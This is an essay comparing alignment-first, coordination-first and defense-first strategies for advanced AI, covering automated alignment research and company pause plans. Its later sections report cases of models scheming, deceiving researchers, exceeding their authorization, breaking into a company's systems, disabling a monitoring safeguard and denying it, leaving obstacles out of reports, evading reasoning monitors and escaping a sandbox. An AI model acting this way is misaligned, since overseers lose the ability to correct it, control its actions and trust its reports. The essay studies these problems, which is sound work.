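# Alignment first, coordination first or defense first: three routes through the transition to advanced AI

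## The three routes and what it means to put one first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build AI systems that outperform human experts at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would go further and outperform the best human experts at nearly every task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts the dangers of this transition into four groups. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Terrorists or careless users could do enormous damage with AI, great powers could go to war over it, and a regime could use it to make its rule permanent.

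Three kinds of work bear on these dangers. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Coordination means agreements or common rules among states or companies that limit how fast or how dangerously they develop AI. Defense, which some writers call resilience, means making society harder to harm with AI, whether the attack comes from people or an AI system. Examples include faster vaccine production and hospital software with fewer security flaws. Most plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI contain some of each. They differ over which has to come first, and part of that disagreement is about what would count as success.

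### Theories of victory

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, proposed a standard under which people who work on AI governance would set out their theory of victory, which consists of an endgame in which catastrophic risk from AI is negligible and a plausible strategy for reaching it. Two people can share an endgame and disagree entirely about strategy. In 1945, for example, Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, and he suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose one, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world authority, but he rejected preventive war and hoped that the Soviet bloc would in time accept an offer to federate.

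Convergence Analysis judges an endgame by its security and by the options it leaves open. A world that survives under an unshakable dictatorship fails because it leaves too few options open. The strategy has to be plausible and call for action, so waiting for a lucky technical obstacle does not qualify. The endgame and strategy together should also be robust, meaning they should work under different assumptions about how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to control. A robust theory of victory will probably be a set of conditional plans, with one for if alignment turns out to be easy and another for if it turns out to be hard.

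The security criterion is strict, and one objection is that people manage most risks continually without ever making them negligible. In a companion post, Convergence Analysis points out that a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99^100). This answers the objection only if the risk stays constant. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total over all future time is about 2 percent. Continual management can therefore count as victory if the risk keeps falling. A stopgap that fails the criterion can still be worth having, and Convergence Analysis allows for a tractable plan that buys time for a lasting one.

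### The bottleneck test

A bottleneck is the problem that people must solve first because they cannot solve the others well enough without it. A problem qualifies only if solving it would let people solve the other two adequately afterwards, and failing to solve it would make the other two impossible to solve adequately, whatever anyone spends on them. "Adequately" means well enough to reduce the total risk to the negligible level that a theory of victory requires.

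People on the alignment route argue that success at alignment would help the other two efforts and that failure would undermine them. Trustworthy AI systems could help check compliance with treaties and develop vaccines. Without such systems, an agreement only postpones the danger, and defenders face an opponent smarter than they are. People on the coordination route think time is scarce. They want to prevent a race because it would cut short both developers' careful research and governments' preparations. People on the defense route expect that someone will build or misuse a dangerous system. They argue that mistakes in alignment and breaches of agreements can be corrected only if society can withstand the harm they cause, and that otherwise a single failure would be enough for disaster.

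Each of these positions can fail only one half of the test. For example, someone can consistently believe that nothing lasting is possible without alignment but deny that alignment would bring the rest, because an aligned system serves its owner, who may be an extortionist or a dictator.

There may also be no bottleneck, meaning no single point whose failure carries through to everything else. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) treats humanity's protections as four layers. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity may ban the research; powerful systems may have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone; or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that threaten them. On this model, any one layer is enough for survival, so none has to come first. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it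 have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. At 10 percent per layer, it is about 66 percent.

Which structure is the right one, and which problem is the bottleneck if there is one, depends on several features of the world that keep returning in the debate:

- Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, such as fully automating AI research. A town that expects a flood in twenty years can build a levee, while a town that expects it on Friday fills sandbags.
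- Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. A workshop that makes its own tools works in a similar way, since each better lathe shortens the work on the next. A short takeoff leaves little time to notice a mistake and correct it.
- A lead is how many months ahead of its nearest rival a developer or country is. A runner who is a minute ahead can stop to tie a shoelace, and one who is a second ahead cannot.
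- The alignment tax is the extra time, money or performance that an aligned system costs compared with an unaligned one, much as fireproofing adds to the price of a house. A builder who is bidding against cheaper rivals has a reason to skip it.
- The offense-defense balance is how costly it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. A match is cheaper than a sprinkler system.

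*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common argument that during takeoff, once AI systems do most AI research, the developer with the best systems also improves them fastest, so a small lead grows until no rival can close it. This argument assumes that rivals cannot steal the leading system, but Barnett and Scher expect that on the current path they could.

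### Four meanings of "first"

Two people can both say "alignment first" and recommend different actions, because "first" has four meanings in AI strategy. It can mean earliest in time, a logical precondition for the rest, first in line for extra money and people, or the aim that prevails when two conflict. On a building site, these can be four different things: the survey comes earliest, the foundations support everything else, the roof may get the next spare dollar, and the fire code overrides the architect's drawings when they clash.

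The bottleneck test identifies a logical precondition, but whether the bottleneck should get extra money also depends on how much progress the money buys. Suppose that people have a 50 percent chance of solving the bottleneck and, if they do, a 90 percent chance of solving each of the other two problems. If they don't solve the bottleneck, they have no chance. Their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 percent. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of solving the bottleneck raises this to 48.6 percent, while adding ten points for either of the other problems raises it to 45 percent. If these improvements cost the same, the money should go to the bottleneck. But if the money that buys ten points elsewhere buys only one point on the bottleneck, spending it on the bottleneck raises the overall chance to only 41.3 percent, and the money should go elsewhere. Someone can therefore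 consistently believe that alignment is the precondition of everything and still fund treaty verification, because they think alignment research has more money than it can use well.

The four meanings of "first" give different answers when a plan serves one aim by means of another, such as a pause for alignment research. Barnett and Scher want a global halt, an agreement to stop raising the capability of the most advanced AI for years or indefinitely. They would keep it in force until researchers have robust solutions to the technical safety problems, which they think could take decades.

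Coordination comes earliest in this plan, starting even before the halt. Barnett and Scher see too little political will for a halt, so they ask governments to build an "off switch" in the meantime, meaning the legal powers, monitoring and institutions that a halt would need. Extra money would naturally go to the off switch at the start and to research once the halt holds, so if putting a route first means giving it the extra money, the order changes partway through. Coordination is also a logical precondition for the research, since Barnett and Scher doubt that researchers can finish while developers race.

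A conflict between the two aims shows more clearly which one comes first. Suppose alignment researchers ask to train a model above the agreed limit because the failures they study appear only in larger models. The plan puts coordination first if it keeps the limit, and alignment first if it grants them an exemption. By the bottleneck test, the plan belongs on the coordination route whatever its purpose. A developer that pauses on its own, using up part of its lead to do safety research, is on the alignment route because it needs nobody else's agreement.

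Some proposed stops have purposes besides alignment. The Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Under those terms, solving alignment completely would not be enough to end the prohibition.

A verified slowdown is a milder form of coordination, in which the parties agree to develop AI more slowly and each can check that the others comply. The main example is Plan A of *AI 2040* (2026), which involves an agreement between the United States and China. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox remark that this slowdown would still feel faster than any period in human history.

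The other hard case is an aligned AI that developers build to defend society. Barnett and Scher describe such an ending, in which American developers use powerful AI to produce defensive technology so good that adversaries with powerful AI of their own can no longer do serious harm. Alignment has to come first here, because a misaligned system couldn't be relied on for defense. Barnett and Scher therefore say that this ending requires alignment to be a relatively easy problem, and they doubt that it is. Much of the money might still go to defense, because factories and equipment are expensive even when a very capable AI designs them. The two priorities would conflict if, for example, a system could repair flaws in hospital software today but needed three more months of alignment testing. Someone who puts alignment first would wait for the tests, while someone who puts defense first may well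 release the system if criminals are already using the flaws.

Under the bottleneck test, whether this plan puts alignment or defense first depends on how capable the defending AI has to be. If only a system far beyond human ability can design the necessary protections, alignment is the bottleneck, and people can build the defenses only after solving it. But some protections don't require such a system. Barnett and Scher themselves mention monitoring DNA synthesis, which could reduce some biological risks at small cost. Someone who thinks such measures would add up to adequate protection is on the defense route and can begin before anyone has solved alignment.

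### Other ways of dividing the field

Convergence Analysis discusses three theories of victory, which do not match alignment, coordination and defense one for one. One is a moratorium, in which states indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold by controlling access to computing power. This belongs to the coordination route. Another, defensive acceleration (a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum), aims for a world in which defensive uses of AI permanently outpace offensive ones. This is the defense route, but if it requires states to slow offensive AI together, it faces the same obstacles as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to another theory than on its own.

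The remaining theory has no counterpart among the three routes. Convergence Analysis calls it an AI Leviathan, meaning a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency strengthened by AI, that could stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer to succeed could create it alone, much as Russell wanted the United States to use its monopoly, or several developers could create it by agreement. Both versions require alignment, and Convergence Analysis finds the theory plausible only if people have solved the problem of technical control.

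Convergence Analysis adds the rule that a Leviathan is not worth building if the first such system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. The rule should instead compare the moratorium's chance of success with the chance that the Leviathan turns out well controlled, at least if failure is equally bad in both cases. For example, if the chance of bad goals is 60 percent and the chance that a moratorium holds is 10 percent, the Leviathan would not be worth building under the original rule, even though its 40 percent chance of success is four times the moratorium's.

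Other authors use different criteria. Barnett and Scher distinguish four scenarios by who restrains AI development and how: a global halt, an American national project that races for dominance, a light touch in which companies carry on much as they do now, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Alignment is not one of the four, but the national project fails without it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write for governments and divide strategy by instrument into deterrence of rivals, nonproliferation to rogue actors, and competitiveness. Deterrence can slow a rival without any agreement, so threats can partly substitute for coordination. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, lists dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization and co-production. The dominance plan has its own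 order, in which the United States first gains a lead and then uses the time this provides for safety work. Amadori and colleagues classify people by what they predict.

Convergence Analysis's companion post summarizes two older lists of scenarios that are closer to the bottleneck question. Hobbhahn and co-authors include a scenario in which many technical and governance measures work in combination, though none is enough alone. Räuker and Aird include one in which humanity "muddles through" with a diverse range of methods. Neither scenario has a bottleneck. Räuker and Aird also include the purest form of the alignment route, in which a single laboratory builds a minimally aligned AI of roughly human generality and uses it to end the period of acute danger.

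## The case for solving alignment first

The argument for putting alignment first has three premises. A powerful misaligned AI would defeat any treaty or defense already in place. A few well-funded developers can solve alignment in the time available, largely by having AI do the research. And an aligned AI would make coordination and defense much easier. If all three are true, alignment passes the bottleneck test, and developers can start work without waiting for any government to agree.

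### What a treaty can do against a misaligned AI

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, thinks a misaligned system might need little more than free access to the internet. It could exploit security holes, copy itself and manipulate people into helping it, until the copies and their helpers were a match for the rest of humanity. A treaty would not bind such a system, and defenses designed against human criminals might not stop it.

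Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, compares AI with nuclear weapons in the podcast episode that Rodriguez and Cox introduced. A country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their builders. If he is right, the country that wins the AI race is in as much danger as the one that loses it.

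The problem with this premise is that a treaty can work before the dangerous system exists. Barnett and Scher designed their halt to prevent anyone from building the system, so the halt never has to restrain it. Defenders of the premise can reasonably answer that agreements lapse and signatories cheat, so somebody will build the system eventually. But that would only show that people have to solve alignment before anyone builds a powerful AI, which could be long after they sign a treaty. Alignment would be necessary for lasting safety, but it would not have to come first.

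The premise also depends on how powerful the system is. People can probably contain a misaligned system about as capable as a human expert, at least if they notice the misalignment in time. The alignment route relies on this, because it uses systems of roughly that level to do alignment research.

### Using AI to do the research

Developers currently align AI systems largely by having people judge the systems' answers and rewarding the good ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that this method would stop working because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore proposed to align a system of roughly human ability first and have many copies of it work on the rest of the problem.

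Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a general version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Developers build an AI agent that can do practical alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. Call it Agent 0.
2. They check that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. OpenAI's version of this step includes automated searches for bad behavior and for suspicious internal workings. OpenAI also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to confirm that the checks would catch them.
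3. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and it joins the research on Agent 2.
5. People hand over more of the work each time. At first they choose the research questions and weigh the evidence themselves. Later the agents propose the questions and draft the safety assessments, and people act more like a foundation deciding which grants to renew.

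The hope is that each agent is only a little more capable than the one before, so that its predecessor can align it. But every handover has to go right. If each has a 95 percent chance of going right and a single mistake is fatal, a series of ten succeeds about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Its demanding standard for success included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the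 team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent.

Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said its research teams would absorb the work. The safety team never had the resources for its more ambitious ideas, so its end is poor evidence about whether automated alignment research can succeed, but better evidence about whether a well-resourced developer will spend on alignment when its product teams want the same chips.

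Karnofsky considers what a company could do with less time than OpenAI gave itself. His imaginary company, Magma, expects to be able to build a transformative AI within a year and has six months to two years before a rival is likely to deploy one. He suggests training for several properties at once, since no known method reliably produces any of them. Magma would train its systems to pursue what people would want if they understood the situation, answer questions honestly, allow people to correct them or shut them down, and make their reasoning easy to follow. It would use other AI systems to help judge their work, and would search for unusual situations in which they misbehave. He concludes that the risk of misaligned AI is serious but not inevitable.

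Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* turns this kind of trial and error into a procedure for the first human-level systems. Developers train a model as usual and audit it at several points with about six largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings or trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if something looks wrong.

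The plan can work without anyone understanding why a model is aligned. It relies on the loop ending after a fairly small number of rounds, and on a model that gets through being very likely to be safe. Whether both hold depends heavily on how often ordinary training produces an aligned model. Suppose that aligned models always pass the audits and misaligned ones pass 1 percent of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, about half are, because the developers will have audited so many more misaligned models.

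Anthropic acknowledges this problem and designed the plan for a world where alignment is neither trivial nor extremely hard. It also expects the method to start failing once systems reason much better than people do. It hopes that by then aligned human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research.

### What automated researchers have done so far

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI can already do some of this work. The study covered ten familiar failures, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small, openly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received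 a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and repeated the process, for up to 48 hours in total.

The scores for each failure came from three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

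For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a separate test hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. With few exceptions, they also held up when another AI system tried to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But it does show how cheaply agents can search, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run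 and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Another experiment more closely resembled the chain of Agents 0, 1 and 2. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt produced a model that scored 65 percent on a test covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is weak evidence about a larger jump in capability, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158).

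*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem the chain has to solve at every link. The paper reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

In both projects the agents worked on problems for which people could score the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important parts of alignment research can't be scored this way. For example, someone has to decide whether good results on an honesty test mean that a system will stay honest once it has real power. Experts disagree about such questions, and their judgment may be wrong in consistent ways. An agent trained to win their approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones they can't see. This can happen even if the agent isn't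 scheming.

People can also make errors when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is false and makes all ten papers wrong, that chance rises to at least 5 percent. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions because they had the same training.

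Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation makes the mistakes harder to catch. To address this, researchers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or break hard questions into parts that people can check. Both approaches have unsolved problems, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study needed neither because they had a score to aim at.

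Even when researchers can measure a failure, measuring it may be slow. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment takes far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

Kokotajlo accepts the basic idea of automated alignment research but thinks its success depends on how much time it gets. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years. He doesn't think a few months would be enough, and he expects AI to take over AI research completely by about the end of 2028, so he wants governments to slow development.

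### Failures that give no warning

In the same interview, Rodriguez asks Kokotajlo why developers can't simply fix each problem as it appears. She cites a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. She expects OpenAI to learn from it and make a repeat much less likely, and wonders why the same approach shouldn't work all the way, without potentially taking years.

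OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorization. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never did. The alignment route depends on corrections of this kind.

Kokotajlo replies that developers can learn only from failures they can see. A capable system that knows it is misaligned might behave well until it no longer needs to. Karnofsky compares the problem to *King Lear*, where the king gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him and finds out what they are really like only after they have power. If a failure stays hidden until it is catastrophic, developers get no chance to learn from it.

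Anthropic replies that a system of roughly human ability would find this very difficult, because it would have to hide its intentions from people who can read its written reasoning and examine its internal workings, and distinguish real opportunities from staged ones. Anthropic also reports essentially no cases so far of a naturally arising misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because it wouldn't include a hidden failure that has not yet done harm. Researchers can get better evidence by secretly training a misaligned model and counting how often their colleagues fail to catch it, but they can build only a few of the many kinds of misaligned model that might arise.

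Developments in late 2026 have weakened one part of Anthropic's reply. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by Gizmodo, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that Astra could evade its monitors mostly in tests that told it to try, and that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers are therefore less able to see why the model behaves better in tests.

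Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, never came out. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. On either account, OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a product because of it, which counts in favor of the alignment route.

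Two further incidents followed in October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard while working on a coding task and denied it when asked. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, decided not to send a security alert because it had been instructed not to send messages. The second case looks more like a misjudged conflict between rules than concealment. OpenAI changed its internal review system to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring.

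In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, after it had resumed training its most capable models without internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That problem is similar to one of the faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it may be close to the kind of system that would do automated alignment research.

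None of this proves that any model has a hidden goal. People discovered all of these failures, and most look like cases of a system giving too much priority to finishing a task. But Anthropic's reply depends on having several independent ways to detect a misaligned model. Two of the main ones are reading the model's reasoning and watching how it behaves in tests, and OpenAI's results suggest that both are becoming less reliable as models improve.

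### One aligned laboratory among several

If Magma succeeds and has a system it can trust, its rivals' systems are still no safer. Solving alignment inside one company removes what Karnofsky calls "action risk", the danger from Magma's own AI, but not "inaction risk", the danger that a less careful developer causes a catastrophe while Magma holds back.

He thinks Magma could reduce the second by using its system. The system could help find and repair security flaws before a misaligned AI exploits them, and improve alignment methods that Magma then shares with its competitors. It could also help governments design rules for AI development and detect violations. These uses are the main support for the premise that aligned AI makes coordination and defense easier.

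Defending against misaligned systems works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Magma would have to keep that advantage as its rivals improved, and its chances of doing so would depend heavily on the length of its lead. Sharing alignment methods helps only if other companies adopt them. The Claude Opus 4.8 experiment is mildly encouraging because the best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which a rival could afford. But a method for failures that nobody can yet measure might cost far more, and a company in a hurry could decline to use it.

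An aligned AI might detect a dangerous project in another country, but a government would have to shut it down. If the other country objected, that would require an agreement or a threat. Karnofsky would have Magma work on enforcement with a government or an international body, ideally one that already had rules in place. Negotiations over those rules would have to begin before Magma finished its research.

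## Spending a lead over rivals on alignment

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down without anyone's agreement. It raises its AI's capabilities as fast as it can, stops just before the most dangerous stage, and does safety work until its rivals have nearly caught up. The plan suits a careful company that doubts governments will act in time. How much safety it provides depends on how long the lead is, how much AI can speed up safety research, and whether the company actually stops.

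### How the plan works

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they need, which also determines how much time they leave for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and a lead secured by the US government might allow one to three. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. It spends those months on preventing misalignment and then quickly hands the remaining work to AI, even if the arrangements are makeshift. Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on improving Plan C and Plan D, in which a small team inside a company has to work with little computing power.

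Plan C of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, nicknamed "Burn the Lead", is similar. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* had earlier used the nickname for something different, a project backed by the US government that would build a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging Chinese competitors.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, also wrote a rough draft of what the company in Plan C should do, which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes. They assume that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will accept large costs to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The plan has four phases:

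1. The company prepares while its systems are still too weak to pose a major danger or to transform safety research. This phase ends when AI speeds up the labor of AI research about threefold.
2. It continues to raise capability, but now treats scheming as a serious possibility and learns how to get useful safety work out of its systems.
3. It pauses once its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, provided that people could trust it. Most of the lead goes into making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work.
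4. It hands over to the AI, which then designs its own successors and makes the strategic decisions. The company keeps part of the lead in reserve, because the AI will need time to proceed safely too.

The pause comes this late because more capable AI does more safety work per month, and because researchers can then study the kind of system they are worried about. Waiting raises the risk of losing control before the pause, which Greenblatt and Larsen accept. They would pause sooner if the company could no longer control its systems, or if its lead were long enough for two pauses.

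The company's rivals are still competing with it after the handover. Like Karnofsky's Magma, the company can share its alignment methods, but if rivals find them too expensive to adopt, the AI has to stay ahead of those rivals, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore want the company to use its AI to gain more time than its lead provides, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement and by demonstrating the dangers to governments.

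### Better than racing, but still bad

In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) describes how "Burn the Lead" unfolds in the scenario. The president spends a year talking to other governments and company heads, but the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors to its data centers, and China won't sign an agreement without them. The leading American company reluctantly pauses when it is on the verge of fully automating AI research. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and AI goes back to improving itself.

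*AI 2040* calls this approach Plan C and describes it as "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". Plan D is racing at almost full speed with as little as 1 percent of resources going to safety. Plan C gives safety researchers more time and computing power, but its authors doubt this is enough, because they expect the safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Their individual estimates of the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan C range from about 20 to about 70 percent.

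Eli Lifland estimates how much time each plan would leave between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world. He gives about 1 year for the race, 1.1 years for a company-led pause, 1.5 years for domestic regulation and 6 years for a verified slowdown. On these rounded figures, the company-led pause adds roughly five weeks. That estimate is a median over many ways of carrying out the pause, including slowdowns as short as a month, so a company that used a nine-month lead well would do considerably better.

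In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that a government or company determined to beat China can adopt only safety measures that keep it ahead, which limits the total delay to a few months. He thinks alignment needs longer, partly because developers would probably have to pause several times on the way to superintelligence and might have to repeat some training runs with a different design. The alignment tax could also lengthen each run. He guesses that these delays would total more than a year.

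A successful pause would also leave other dangers in place. Marsh thinks China might respond to a race between American companies by escalating toward war, and that this risk may be no smaller than if the US government ran the race itself.

### How much research fits into a lead

An example with invented numbers shows how long a lead the plan requires. Suppose that the remaining alignment work would take people five years, and that AI speeds all of it up tenfold, to six months. A company with a nine-month lead can finish the work and keep three months in reserve for the period after the handover, while a company with a four-month lead would use up its lead two months before finishing.

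If AI can't speed up a fifth of the work, that fifth still takes a year and the rest takes 4.8 months. The total is 16.8 months, longer than either lead. Faster AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would still need a year even if the other four-fifths took no time. At a tenfold speedup, the company could finish within nine months only if the slow part were no more than about 5.6 percent of the work, or a little over three months out of five years.

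Some of the work is probably slow, such as experiments on failures that take days to appear. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the main limit during the pause. People would have to hold the AI back until they understood its research well enough to check it, and a smarter AI would not make them read faster.

The five-year figure is also a guess, and the example is sensitive to it. If people needed ten years, which Kokotajlo doubts would be enough, the work would still take a year even if all of it went ten times faster, which is longer than the longest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C.

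### How long the leads are

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models using its index of general capability. Since 2023, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open, meaning anyone could download them, so the gap also roughly indicates how long a capability stays out of general reach.

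The leads between American companies are much shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. On September 7, the two models shared first place on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. By the end of the month, Anthropic was ahead with Claude Opus 5.5.

Both indexes cover only models that people outside the companies can test. A company may have a much better model in its own data centers, and that is the model that matters in Plan C. But if the public scores are even roughly right, the United States has a lead of several months to use for alignment work, and its leading company has a lead of a few weeks.

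A close domestic rival can greatly shorten the time a leading company has to pause and work on alignment. A company that is seven months ahead of China but three weeks ahead of a reckless American competitor can pause for only three weeks without losing its lead. Domestic regulation could let it use more of the seven months by making the competitor pause too, but the company would then depend on the government for the longer pause.

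Theft can remove a lead overnight, because a copied model works as well as the original. Publishing research erodes a lead more gradually, because rivals no longer have to do that research themselves. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on a released model's answers.

If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, China slows down whenever the American companies do, so they lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that in this case American companies could move as fast as China would by itself. Kokotajlo also believes that slowing the United States would slow China. The argument holds only if American companies slow down together, and it fails if the stolen system can already automate AI research, because China would then no longer need anything from the leader.

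A company can also waste its lead by stopping too early, when its AI is still too weak to help much, or too late, when the AI it relies on may already be deceiving it. Greenblatt and Larsen think companies are more likely to stop too late. They expect most will never make a deliberate handover and will keep scaling until people can no longer follow what the AI is doing.

### What companies have done so far

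Anthropic has made the length of its lead a condition for pausing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company acting alone has a reason to set this condition, because pausing without a lead may only put a less careful developer in front. But with leads as short as they were in September, the condition would seldom be met.

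Other companies face the same difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that any company slowing down alone would lose too much ground to its rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for a slowdown.

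Less than three weeks later, OpenAI did slow down alone. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for models OpenAI was preparing to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

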